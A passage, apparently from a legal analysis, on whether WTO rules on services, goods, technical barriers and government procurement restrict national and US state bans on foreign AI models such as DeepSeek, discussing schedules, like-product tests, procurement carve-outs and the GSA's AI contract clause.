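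Under that approach, "data processing" is a very generic term, and the United States would struggle to argue that the meaning of its own entry was fixed in 1994. Its best reply is that both cases concerned new ways to deliver an old service, since people placed bets and bought music long before the internet. Peng asks how to tell a new way of supplying a service from a new service, and warns that the Appellate Body's approach, taken to an extreme, would automatically extend every commitment to each new generation of technology. The reply is weaker for an API, where customers buy processing by the unit much as they did from the computer bureaus of the 1980s, than for a chatbot that people use as a companion.

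China has already argued that old WTO commitments cover new services. After the Trump administration tried to stop Americans from downloading TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China told other WTO members at a meeting that the two apps provided services the United States had promised to open, including advertising, computer, telecommunications and entertainment services. *App Bans and International Trade Obligations* (2020), a trade law blog post, quotes an official's account of the meeting, at which China also criticised India's app bans. China did not take either complaint to a panel.

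### What four governments promised

The table gives the main entries for computer services in the United States' *Schedule of Specific Commitments* (1994) and in three other schedules. It covers two of the four modes of supply: supply from abroad, which is how most foreign chatbots and APIs reach their users, and supply through a local company.

| Government | Computer services from abroad | Through a local company |
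|---|---|---|
| United States (1994) | No limits, except for airline reservation systems | No limits, with the same exception |
| EU (1994, for its twelve members at the time) | No limits | No limits |
| China (on joining in 2001) | No limits on data processing | Joint venture required for some kinds of service |
| India (1994) | No commitment | Foreign ownership of up to 51 per cent |

A lawyer might argue that a user who reaches a foreign server is consuming the service abroad. That would make no difference for these four, because each made the same entry for consumption abroad as for cross-border supply.

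The American schedule does not use the UN codes, but this does not necessarily leave the United States free to define its terms narrowly. The United States had also left the codes out of the commitment at issue in the gambling dispute, and the Appellate Body still used the 1991 list to interpret it. During the Doha talks, the United States offered in its *US Revised Services Offer* to adopt the UN code for computer services as a whole, but the offer depended on concessions from other members and never became binding.

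China's entry looks as generous as the American one, but China made a separate and much narrower commitment on value-added telecommunications, which include online information retrieval and online data processing. Under that commitment, foreign companies may operate only through joint ventures and own at most 50 per cent of them. If the United States challenged China's blocking of ChatGPT, it would classify the service as data processing, and China would classify it as telecommunications. Each could cite W/120, where the two categories overlap.

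### Technical requirements for goods

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) adds obligations for some rules on goods. It covers "technical regulations", which are mandatory rules on the characteristics of an identifiable product or the methods for producing it, and the procedures for checking compliance. These rules must not discriminate, though some distinctions that serve a legitimate purpose are allowed. They must also restrict trade no more than necessary, and governments must generally base them on relevant international standards where these exist. A government planning a rule without such a basis must notify other members if the rule could significantly affect their trade.

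The TBT agreement doesn't apply to services. If a government required every AI model in an insulin pump to pass a reliability test, the agreement would apply, but the same test for an online medical chatbot would fall under the GATS alone. A test for downloaded weights would fall under the TBT agreement only if the weights were goods. The agreement also doesn't cover specifications that public bodies set for their own purchases.

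Rules based on nationality may also fall outside the TBT agreement. The EU banned seal products but made an exception for traditional hunts by indigenous communities. In 2014 the Appellate Body found that the identity of the hunter and the purpose of the hunt were not characteristics of the product. By analogy, "no driving software from a Chinese-controlled company" describes the maker rather than the software. Such a rule would still be subject to the GATT, but it would probably avoid the TBT agreement's extra requirements, which apply to technical tests imposed on everyone. A panel could still find that the rule concerned a production method, a question the seal ruling left open.

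Members already bring AI rules to the TBT Committee, where they can question one another's drafts. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a World Trade Institute working paper, examines their notifications and complaints.

### The lapsed moratorium on customs duties

In 1998 WTO members agreed to a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which they renewed every few years until it expired in March 2026 at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. Jose reports that both had offered a two-year extension, in line with past practice. The moratorium had still not been renewed after the General Council met in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes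 Without Decisions*.

The lapse affects only duties, so it does not change whether a ban on a foreign chatbot is lawful. The promise not to charge duties was a political commitment that no member could have enforced through a WTO panel. Members never agreed on what it covered. India and Indonesia, among others, read it as protecting the signal but not the film or program the signal carries.

India is now free to put a customs duty on foreign chatbots, though it would need a way to collect it. In the United States, the EU and China, a duty that fell only on foreign chatbots would probably breach national treatment commitments on computer services. A percentage duty on open weights would raise little, because developers such as DeepSeek release them for free. The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions never covered devices, which are subject to ordinary tariffs.

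Groups of members have tried to replace the promise among themselves. Sixty-seven members have agreed to apply an electronic commerce agreement that permanently bans such duties between them, although other members have blocked its addition to the WTO's rules. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported that China defends the arrangement, India has questioned its legal basis, and the United States says it is not a WTO agreement. A separate group, which had 23 members by May 2026, made a similar pledge.

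### Which duties bind which government

The table combines the four forms with the four schedules, on the assumption that chatbots and APIs count as computer services. It does not cover exceptions or government purchases.

| Form of the model | United States and EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from abroad | National treatment, MFN, market access | The same if it is data processing; MFN and the joint-venture terms if it is telecommunications | MFN only |
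| API from abroad | National treatment, MFN, market access | The same, with a stronger case for data processing | MFN only |
| Downloaded weights, as a service | National treatment, MFN, market access | Probably the same | MFN only |
| Downloaded weights, as a good | National treatment, MFN, no import bans | The same | The same |
| Model in a device | National treatment, MFN, no import bans, TBT for technical rules | The same | The same |

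Whether downloaded weights are a good or a service matters most in India. In 2020 India and South Africa listed software among the products that had moved from physical to digital form and could count as digitised goods. If a WTO panel agreed and extended that view to model weights, India would owe national treatment to foreign open-weight models, which it does not owe to foreign chatbots. The United States would gain little from either classification, because it owes national treatment to goods and made full commitments on computer services.

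## When a restriction denies national treatment

To show that a restriction breaches national treatment, the complaining government must prove that the foreign service or supplier is "like" a domestic one and that the restriction treats it less favourably. An MFN claim has the same two elements.

### Likeness as competition

In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), a dispute over a French ban on asbestos, the WTO Appellate Body explained why the likeness of goods depends on competition. It reasoned that if two products do not and could not compete, a government's burdening one cannot protect the other. It declined to say how close the competition has to be.

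Panels usually consider four criteria: the products' physical properties, their uses, consumers' attitudes to them and their tariff classification. Most of these come from a 1970 working party report on border taxes, and they are only a way to organize the evidence. A panel cannot reach its conclusion after looking at just one criterion, which was one of the mistakes the asbestos panel made.

For services, panels adapt these criteria and also compare the suppliers, because customers choosing a bank or a lawyer care who provides the service. There is plenty of evidence that chatbots compete with one another. For example, the popularity of DeepSeek's app in the United States suggests that many people saw it as an alternative to ChatGPT.

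### Whether danger makes a model unlike

A government might argue that a dangerous model and a safe one are not alike. The best precedent is the WTO dispute over France's asbestos ban. Canada, which exported chrysotile asbestos, complained that France still allowed the cellulose, glass and PVA fibres that replace it. The panel found the fibres alike because they could do the same job in a few applications. It refused to consider the health risk at this step, reasoning that the GATT has a separate exception for health.

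The Appellate Body reversed the panel. It found that the tendency of asbestos to cause cancer was "a defining aspect of the physical properties" of the fibre. The danger could also affect demand, because manufacturers cannot ignore customers' fear of a product. Since the fibres differed so much physically, Canada had a very heavy burden to prove that they nevertheless competed, and it had not done so. The national treatment claim therefore failed without reliance on the health exception.

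This argument is harder to make for AI. In the asbestos case, the danger mattered to likeness because of its possible effect on competition. If a chatbot explains to a criminal how to write malware, the harm falls on other people, not on the user. The criminal prefers the less safe model, and a student who wants help with an essay may never notice the difference. Unless customers turn away from the unsafe model, it still competes with the safe one. The danger would matter more for a product such as a diagnostic model, because its errors would hurt the hospital that buys it.

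The evidence of danger was also unusually strong for asbestos. International bodies had recognised chrysotile as a carcinogen since 1977, and the panel's experts confirmed that the cancers linked to it are nearly always fatal. A model's safety test score is weaker evidence, and it can change when a new version is released or the host adds a filter.

One of the three Appellate Body members who heard the case wrote separately that the evidence of cancer was enough to show the fibres were not "like" products, and doubted that likeness should be a fundamentally economic question. That view would help a government that could prove a particular model was gravely dangerous, but the other two members did not adopt it.

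### When origin is the only difference

If a measure distinguishes between products or suppliers only by origin, a panel can presume that they are alike. China once barred companies with foreign investors from wholesaling imported reading materials but allowed wholly Chinese-owned companies to do it. The panel saw no need to compare the two groups in detail, because some companies in each could be the same in every respect except nationality. The same presumption would probably apply to a rule that no Chinese company may offer a chatbot, so China would not have to prove that DeepSeek competes with ChatGPT.

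The presumption is narrower for services than for goods. The leading case is the WTO Appellate Body's 2016 report in *Argentina – Measures Relating to Trade in Goods and Services*, better known as *Argentina–Financial Services*. Argentina had applied eight measures to dealings with countries it classed as not cooperating on tax transparency. For example, it taxed certain interest payments to lenders in those countries as if the whole payment were profit.

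When Panama complained, Argentina replied that the banks were not alike because banks in tax havens sell secrecy, while its own sell a tightly regulated service, according to *How to Disappear a Panel Report* (2016), a blog post on the case. The panel said it could not compare the services on the facts before it, and found them alike "by reason of origin".

The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that the services and suppliers were alike. The panel had doubted that origin was the only ground for treating suppliers differently, because a country's tax rules decided which group it was in. The panel therefore had to compare the services and suppliers properly. A defending government can rebut the presumption that they are alike by showing that the measure relies on something besides origin, or that another factor, such as access to tax information, affects how the suppliers compete.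 Third World Network reported that the Appellate Body took no view on whether the banks were alike.

Panama had objected that governments always have some reason for treating countries differently, and that a measure still distinguishes by origin whatever the reason. The objection is a good one, because a government can nearly always replace a list of countries with a list of criteria that those countries happen to meet. The Appellate Body avoided deciding the point by holding that, even if Panama was right, the panel still had to examine Argentina's evidence about competition.

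The EU's proposed list of high-risk suppliers raises the same problem. Van den Bossche (2026), in *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0*, argues that a complainant could rely on the presumption because the proposal distinguishes suppliers by their links to a designated country. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, now advises the law firm King & Wood. The EU could reply, as Argentina did, that it would designate countries for their laws and conduct, such as a failure to cooperate over cyberattacks.

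Van den Bossche thinks a complainant would win a full comparison anyway, since the products have the same uses and expert buyers judge them on technical differences. That is persuasive for a router or a solar inverter but less certain for a chatbot, because a bank's security staff may refuse to send documents to a Chinese company however well its model performs. The EU would need evidence that enough customers behave this way to affect the market.

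If a government banned public use of DeepSeek for the reasons given in the US federal order, such as flaws in its iPhone app, it could plausibly argue that origin was not the only ground. A panel would then probably make the full comparison between DeepSeek and domestic models.

### Less favourable treatment

The complainant does not have to show lost sales to establish this element, because Article III protects the opportunity to compete on equal terms, not any particular volume of trade.

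A measure can therefore harm foreign suppliers before it excludes any of them. In September 2026 Geraldo Vidigal, a trade law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, wrote an opinion on the EU proposal at the request of the law firm VVGB Advocaten. According to the Amsterdam Center for International Law (2026), he found that companies established in the EU and owned and controlled by EU nationals could never be designated high-risk suppliers, whatever they did. A hospital choosing a ten-year software contract would have a reason to prefer such a company even if the Commission had not designated any supplier.

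Article XVII of the GATS provides that even formally identical treatment is less favourable if it worsens the competitive position of foreign services or suppliers. According to *MFN and the GATS*, the Appellate Body reached a similar result for the most-favoured-nation (MFN) duty in services in a dispute over bananas, upholding a finding that the duty covers discrimination in practice as well as in law.

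A restriction can deny national treatment without mentioning any country, as an American law on flavoured cigarettes did. Congress banned flavours such as clove to discourage young people from smoking but exempted menthol. Most clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, and most menthol cigarettes were American. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled against the United States under the TBT agreement, partly because menthol also makes smoking easier to start. A rule on AI would run a similar risk if it banned models with a weakness common in Chinese ones but exempted models with a comparable weakness common in American ones.

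An extra burden on a foreign company does not always deny it national treatment. The Dominican Republic required all cigarette companies to post the same bond, which cost an importer more per cigarette because it sold fewer of them. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that this was not less favourable treatment, because the importer's small market share explained the difference. It later limited this reasoning. A complainant must now show a genuine link between the measure and the harm to imports, but need not prove that foreign origin explains the harm. Under a footnote to GATS Article XVII, governments also do not have to compensate for disadvantages inherent in being foreign, such as unfamiliarity with the local language.

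### Why a good motive doesn't count at this step

The TBT agreement allows a rule to burden imports if the burden comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The GATT and the GATS have no such test for deciding whether a rule discriminates. In the dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the exception for indigenous hunts was open to hunters from several countries. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified, but most Canadian and Norwegian ones did not. The Appellate Body found that the exception breached the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, even though its purpose was to protect Inuit communities.

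The EU had wanted the TBT test to apply under the GATT as well. This position has some support because both agreements use the words "treatment no less favourable", as the United States pointed out in a submission reproduced in the blog post *Seal Products and the Scope of GATT Article III:4* (2014). But the GATT, unlike the TBT agreement, has a separate list of exceptions for legitimate aims. If a good motive could defeat the claim at this step, governments would seldom need those exceptions.

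The Appellate Body took the same approach to services in *Argentina–Financial Services*. The panel had considered Argentina's lack of access to tax information in deciding whether treatment was less favourable. The Appellate Body rejected this, holding that the test for less favourable treatment does not include a separate inquiry into a regulator's concerns. Such concerns can affect likeness if they change what customers want. Otherwise they belong under an exception, where the defending government has to prove its case.

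### The same model from two hosts

Suppose three companies offer chatbots to the American public. DeepSeek runs its own model on servers in China. A company in Ohio runs an identical copy of the weights on its own machines. A third company, also American, runs its own model, which scores the same as DeepSeek's on a safety test.

DeepSeek and the Ohio company offer nearly the same service, since the same weights produce the same kind of answers. The main difference is who holds the users' data and which government can demand it. This difference makes the services unlike only if it affects customers' choices enough to weaken competition between them. American businesses that handle confidential documents may well insist on the Ohio company, but many people seem not to mind using DeepSeek, judging by its downloads in 2025.

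DeepSeek and the American model differ more, perhaps in price, style and willingness to discuss Chinese politics. They are still probably alike, because they do the same work for the same people, and their equal test scores leave the government without its easiest safety argument. Models with equal scores may not be equally dangerous, since a test can miss a hidden instruction, but the government would have to show that this possibility affects competition.

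The Ohio company and the American model are probably alike too, but this matters little for trade in services because both suppliers are American, and national treatment does not protect one domestic company from another.

The table shows which obligations four possible bans would breach, given the United States' full commitment on computer services. It assumes that all three services are alike and does not consider exceptions.

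| What the government bans | National treatment | MFN |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | Breach | Breach if chatbots from third countries stay |
| Any service that runs DeepSeek's weights | Breach towards DeepSeek; towards the Ohio company only if weights are goods | Breach if chatbots from third countries stay |
| Any service that runs on servers in China | Probably a breach, since mostly Chinese companies would suffer | Probably a breach |
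| The American model only | No breach | No breach |

A ban on DeepSeek's own service is hard to defend as a measure against a dangerous model, because services in Ohio could still offer the same model. If weights were goods, China could more easily challenge a ban on every service that runs DeepSeek's weights, because it could argue directly that the United States prevented people in Ohio from using an imported product while letting them use American weights.

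The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic raises no national treatment claim because a government may treat its own companies worse than foreign ones (see the last row).

### A published test for every model

A government could avoid naming countries by barring every model, whatever its origin, that fails a published evaluation. A panel would still compare the models that pass with those that fail, and might well find them to be like products. But the Appellate Body noted in the asbestos case that a government may distinguish between like products without necessarily treating imports less favourably. The restriction would deny national treatment if it treated the whole group of like foreign products less favourably than the whole group of like domestic ones.

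The Cisco test that Virginia's governor cited against DeepSeek shows how awkward this comparison can be. In January 2025 Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on six models. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none, Meta's Llama 3.1 blocked 4 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 14 per cent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 36 per cent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64 per cent and OpenAI's o1-preview 74 per cent.

A rule with a pass mark of 50 per cent would have barred DeepSeek, the only Chinese model tested, and three of the five American ones. China could point out that both models that passed were American, and the United States could answer that most of its own models had failed. A panel would want to know how other Chinese models performed, because one is too few to support a firm conclusion. If the pass mark had been 2 per cent, the rule would have barred only DeepSeek, and China's case would have been much stronger.

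The evaluation could also put foreign developers at a disadvantage without mentioning them, for example if the government tested models only in English, accepted results only from domestic laboratories or exempted models already on sale. In a service sector that the country has committed to open, Article VI of the GATS also requires the government to apply its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. A public test, the same prompts for everyone and a chance to submit an improved model would help the government meet this requirement.

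The test would probably not count as a quota, since any number of models could pass it. But if no model could pass, the rule would amount to a prohibition, and a complainant could rely on the gambling ruling.

An honest, well-designed test could still breach national treatment if it excluded most Chinese models and few American ones. The government's safety motive would then matter only under an exception. But the government would be in a far better position than one that banned Chinese models outright, because it could show that it applied the same standard to its own companies.

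### China's objections at the WTO

China has made arguments of this kind since 2020. On July 1 of that year, Caixin's *India’s Ban on Chinese Apps May Violate WTO Rules, Chinese Embassy Says* reported that the Chinese embassy in New Delhi had accused India of singling out Chinese apps on "ambiguous and far-fetched grounds" and abusing the security exceptions. At a meeting of the WTO's Council for Trade in Services the same day, China made a similar complaint about Australia's rules on 5G networks. Australia replied that the rules were consistent with its obligations, according to the WTO's *Members discuss challenges and opportunities of online services trade amid COVID-19 crisis*.

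China complained about the app bans at a meeting of the same council on October 2, 2020. *China Accuses India of Discriminatory Trade Measures* (Suneja, 2020) reported that China objected to India's ban, which by then covered 234 apps, most of them Chinese. China also said that the American restrictions on TikTok and WeChat lacked objective and transparent criteria, burdened trade more than necessary and should have been notified to the council. The United States answered that a thorough review had found specific security risks in both apps. *App Bans and International Trade Obligations* noted that the United States did not invoke the security exception.

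China had a better national treatment claim against the United States than against India, which had made no commitment on computer services supplied from abroad. Its best argument against India was most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment, because American apps that also collected a great deal of data remained available. India would have to answer that the Chinese apps were unlike the American ones, or that an exception applied.

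In 2026 China turned to the EU's cybersecurity proposal, first raising it in the WTO's goods council, which met on May 20–21, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms* (2026). Feng's *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026) reported only one EU reply from that meeting. It concerned a separate industrial bill, which the EU said was still open to revision.

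*WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act* (Kanth, 2026) reports that, at the services council of June 2–4, China claimed breaches of market access, national treatment and MFN, and accused the EU of disguised industrial protectionism. China pointed to EU commitments on data processing, databases, software and computer maintenance, which only a few member states had qualified. It said the proposed revision would stop high-risk suppliers from maintaining and repairing equipment, and would restrict data processing from designated countries. The data processing restriction could affect a company that sells access to a model running in China.

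The European Commission has defended the proposal only briefly. Its impact assessment states that the options are compatible with WTO commitments and that the aim of securing supply chains would justify any restriction of trade. Van den Bossche calls this a "bold assertion" unsupported by analysis. The Commission may well have a good defence under an exception, but the aim of securing supply chains does not rebut the claim of less favourable treatment.

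### Why China has not brought a case

Raising a concern in a WTO council takes little effort and produces no ruling. China repeated its objection to India's app measures in June 2025 and again in June 2026, but had not filed a formal dispute. IDSA (2020), an Indian defence research institute, thought a Chinese complaint unlikely because of China's own digital protectionism. Bermingham, in *TikTok, WeChat bans by US and India broke WTO rules, China says*, cited experts who expected the other side to countersue over the foreign apps and websites that China blocks. China's narrow commitments would give it some defence, but it would have to explain its internet filters to a panel.

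The American restrictions of 2020 never took full effect. US courts blocked them, and President Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021. The law that later forced the sale of TikTok was a new measure, and the sale has removed much of the reason to challenge it.

The EU proposal is not yet law, so China cannot yet ask a panel to rule against it. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reported that the proposal was still at an early stage of the legislative process in September. Van den Bossche expects China to bring a case if the EU adopts the proposal unchanged, perhaps against Germany and France as well. China has also threatened to retaliate without waiting for a ruling. In April 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said in *Spokesperson's Remarks on the Proposal for Revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act* that it would have to take countermeasures if the EU went ahead and discriminated against Chinese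 companies.

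## Government purchasing and the actions of states

Most restrictions on DeepSeek cover what governments buy or allow on their own machines. WTO rules limit governments much less when they buy for their own use than when they regulate the market, so China would have a much weaker case against these restrictions than against a ban on public use.

### What the purchasing carve-outs cover

In 1946 the United States proposed that governments should not discriminate when they bought goods. Negotiators dropped the idea because they expected to need exceptions almost as broad as the rule. Article III:8 of the GATT instead exempts from national treatment the rules on products that "governmental agencies" purchase for "governmental purposes", unless the agency buys them to resell commercially or to make goods for commercial sale. Article XIII of the GATS uses nearly the same wording for services and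 also exempts procurement rules from MFN and market access obligations.

The GATT does not state whether government purchases of goods are also exempt from the MFN duty, but they probably are. In a 2005 dispute over European shipbuilding subsidies, a panel found that the MFN duty did not extend to subsidies that Article III:8 exempts from national treatment. The same reasoning would apply to purchasing.

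The Appellate Body interpreted the GATT carve-out in a 2013 case about electricity in Ontario. The province paid a guaranteed price for wind and solar power, but only to generators that used a minimum share of locally made equipment. When Japan and the EU complained, Canada replied that the province was simply buying electricity. The Appellate Body rejected this defence because the province bought electricity but discriminated against foreign equipment. The carve-out applies only if the product the government buys competes with the product it shuts out. India lost a dispute over solar cells for the same reason in 2016.

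Part of the federal DeepSeek order covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. If an agency must refuse a coding assistant made in Ohio because it contains DeepSeek's model, the government is buying assistants but discriminating against a component. The Appellate Body left open whether the procurement carve-out covers discrimination against the inputs of a product the government buys. The United States has a better argument than Ontario had, because the agency would receive the model along with the assistant, whereas electricity contains no part of the turbine.

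### The Government Procurement Agreement

Some WTO members have given up part of this freedom among themselves through the Government Procurement Agreement (GPA). Its 22 parties, counting the EU as one, include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Each party must treat the others' goods, services and suppliers no less favourably than its own. It may not treat a locally established supplier worse because of foreign ownership.

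These duties apply only to the agencies, goods and services that a party lists, and only to contracts above a certain value. For the central government's purchases of goods and services, the threshold is usually 130,000 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or somewhat under $200,000. The American list excludes some kinds of data processing, such as time-sharing on a remote computer, and the United States could argue that this exclusion covers chatbot subscriptions.

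China is not a party to the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA). When it joined the WTO it promised to open negotiations on joining the GPA, and it applied in 2007, but the parties have judged its offers too narrow. The United States therefore has no obligations to Chinese suppliers under the agreement. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 also generally forbids agencies to buy products from countries outside the agreement when a contract falls within it, partly to encourage those countries to join.

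The GPA's security clause, Article III, lets a party take any action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in connection with buying arms, ammunition or war materials, or with purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". Unlike the WTO's general security exception, the clause does not require a war or an emergency. No panel has interpreted it, so it is unsettled whether the buying government alone decides what is indispensable. A model for analysing satellite images would probably qualify either way, but a chatbot that drafts press releases for the Department of Agriculture seems less likely to.

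### The edge of the carve-out

Virginia's ban on state employees downloading DeepSeek's app is a difficult case because the app is free. The GATS carve-out for government purchasing covers services that agencies have "purchased". On a literal reading, Virginia would have to justify refusing DeepSeek's free service under WTO rules, but not its paid one. A panel would probably avoid this odd result by treating the ban as an employer's choice of office tools, though the wording offers little support for that reading.

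Virginia also bars visitors from using DeepSeek on their own phones over a state wireless network. The visitor is the customer and the state acquires nothing, so the carve-out for government purchasing should not apply. But a complaint is unlikely because visitors can switch to a mobile connection.

Universities raise questions about both government purchasing and the actions of states. In the Ontario case, the Appellate Body described governmental agencies as bodies that act for the government within the powers it has given them. It read "governmental purposes" to include what the government provides to people as part of its public functions. A state university that licenses a chatbot for its students fits that description reasonably well, but a block on the campus network does not. The University of Texas at Austin blocked TikTok on its network in January 2023, which also affected students'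 own phones. A rule specifying which chatbots private universities license would be ordinary regulation.

Contractors are the most important case commercially. A government can refuse a product that contains DeepSeek's model, but the carve-out would not cover an order to remove the model from the versions a contractor sells to private customers. The federal order does not appear to go that far. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a removal order can reach systems that a contractor runs for an agency. It reaches a contractor's other systems only if they count as "information technology", which federal law defines roughly as equipment that the contract requires the contractor to use. Many companies would still choose to drop the model everywhere, because one version is cheaper to maintain than two.

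Congress went further against Huawei in section 889 of the defence authorisation act passed in 2018. It forbids agencies to contract with a company that uses certain Huawei equipment as a substantial part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. When an agency buys legal advice, for example, the rule can discriminate against the routers the law firm uses. The Ontario ruling makes that discrimination very hard to defend as government purchasing. A rule barring agencies from contracting with any company that uses a Chinese AI model anywhere in its business would have the same weakness.

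State pension funds mostly fall outside these rules for a different reason. In November 2024 Governor Abbott told Texas agencies to sell their Chinese investments. A fund that sells its Alibaba shares is not choosing a supplier, and the sale does not stop Alibaba from offering its models in Texas, so there is probably no trade in services for the GATS to protect. If the fund instead refused to license Alibaba's model for its own analysts, its decision would probably count as procurement for a governmental purpose because it manages public employees' pensions, although a complainant could point out that it invests much as a private fund does.

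### Exclusion and removal orders under the 2018 Act

Federal agencies used to deal with risky suppliers individually or in small groups. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created the Federal Acquisition Security Council to coordinate the agencies' efforts. An official from the White House budget office chairs the council, and its members include the Pentagon, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security.

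The council can evaluate a supplier on its own initiative, at an agency's request, or because a private party, including a competitor, has given it information it finds credible. It considers what data the product can reach, whether the product sends data abroad, whether a foreign government owns or influences the supplier, and what the laws of the supplier's home country require. If it recommends an order, it must summarise the less intrusive measures it considered and explain why they were not reasonably available.

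The supplier then receives a confidential notice and has 30 days to object. The council can withdraw the recommendation if the supplier has reduced the risk enough. Otherwise, three officials decide for their own parts of the government: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. This is why the DHS order against DeepSeek did not cover national security systems.

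An exclusion order bars future purchases, and a removal order requires a product to be removed from systems already in use. The official who issued an order must review it at least once a year and may narrow it but not widen it. The supplier can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The regulations rule out an order based solely on foreign ownership. During the consultation on the rules, one commenter argued that weighing a supplier's foreign ties at all was inconsistent with trade treaties. The Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) disagreed, because foreign ties were only one factor among many and did not have to be decisive. This is a weak answer in trade law, since a rule can put foreign suppliers at a disadvantage without making their nationality decisive. The exemption for government purchasing is a much better answer. For suppliers from GPA parties,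 such as the Swiss company Acronis, the government would need either to show that the agreement did not cover the purchase or to rely on the agreement's security clause. The council's written record of alternatives could help it rely on that clause.

### The GSA's clause on AI contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a much broader approach in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to use "only American AI Systems" and prohibited foreign systems, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The draft did not distinguish allies from adversaries, so it would have excluded France's Mistral as well as DeepSeek.

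The draft created more legal risk under trade law with allies than with China. The EU could have complained under the GPA about any covered contract, and the United States would have struggled to argue that every purchase of a chatbot was indispensable for national security. The draft also applied to AI that contractors used on a contract, even if the government never received it. A consultancy that used Mistral's model to prepare a report for an agency would have broken the clause. That resembles the Ontario case, because the government would have been buying reports but discriminating against software.

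Contractors objected mainly on practical grounds, including that the ban covered open-source data and research from abroad. The GSA published a revision on June 17. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the revision replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize the use of" language models under American jurisdiction and control. It allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, if they brought no risk of foreign control. The preference for American models remained, so a GPA party could still have argued that the clause disadvantaged its suppliers. The obligations also extended down the supply chain to developers and operators who might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*,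 2026).

The GSA announced the final version of the clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to the blog Inside Government Contracts. It is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's usual regulations that operates as policy until the GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The GSA planned to add it in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts from which agencies across the government order. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI and generally does not cover contractors' internal tools (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). That brings it much closer to ordinary government purchasing, and so to what the WTO carve-outs for procurement cover.

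The final clause still contains requirements on origin, ownership and foreign control, but it treats some open models more leniently. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a model is "fully open" if its developer has published its code and training data as well as its parameters. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements on to their subcontractors for fully open models. This exception does not cover open-weight models, for which only the parameters are published. It therefore excludes DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek has not published its training data, and it also excludes Meta's Llama models.

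The distinction has a security reason, since outsiders can search published training data for signs of tampering. The chipmaker Nvidia had asked the GSA for a different principle, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The GSA adopted part of it by limiting the duties that contractors must pass on to subcontractors that handle government data. A contractor that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, with no connection to China, still gets no exception for keeping the data in the United States.

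### State governments and WTO law

WTO rules cover measures taken by US states, even though the states are not WTO members. Article I:3 of the GATS defines a member's measures to include those of "central, regional or local governments and authorities", and requires each member to take the reasonable steps available to it to make those governments comply. The GATT has a similar rule. If a Texas measure broke a US commitment, China would bring its complaint against the United States, and any authorised retaliation could fall on exports from other states, such as Iowa.

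India challenged renewable energy incentives in eight US states, including Washington and California, because they favoured locally made equipment. In 2019 a WTO panel found that most of the incentives denied national treatment. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which stopped hearing cases before ruling on the appeal.

The commitment on computer services therefore also binds states when they regulate the public. In 2023 Montana passed a law banning TikTok statewide, but a federal judge blocked it on constitutional grounds before it took effect. Had the law survived, Montana could not have relied on the purchasing carve-out, because it was acting as a regulator. State bans on DeepSeek are much less vulnerable to a trade challenge because they mostly cover official devices.

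The GPA binds only the 37 states that agreed to let the federal government list them. Texas, New York and Tennessee are on the list, but Virginia is not. Some states listed only particular agencies. Switzerland is a party to the GPA, so it could in principle object if Texas rejected Kaspersky's Swiss arm for a large enough contract with a listed agency.

Companies cannot make these arguments in US courts. The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, which brought the WTO treaties into US law, allows only the federal government to sue to strike down a state law for breaching them. The government has shown no interest in doing so. Purchasing is a partial exception because federal regulations implement the GPA. A French supplier that lost a covered federal contract because of its nationality could file a protest under those regulations, but a Chinese supplier could not.

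Companies can still challenge state restrictions under other parts of American law. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law penalising companies that did business in Burma, now Myanmar, when they bid for state contracts. The EU and Japan complained under the GPA but suspended the case while an American trade association sued in federal court. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the law in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* because it interfered with Congress's sanctions on Burma, and the WTO case lapsed without a ruling. A company on the Texas list would find it harder to argue that the state is interfering with federal policy now that federal agencies must also remove DeepSeek.

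## What the security exception requires after Russia–Traffic in Transit

When a ban on public use of a foreign AI model breaches trade rules, the security exception usually fits the government's stated reasons best. Governments had argued since the 1940s about what this exception requires and who decides whether a state has met its conditions, but no panel interpreted it until April 2019, when one ruled on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over freight traffic.

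### The text, clause by clause

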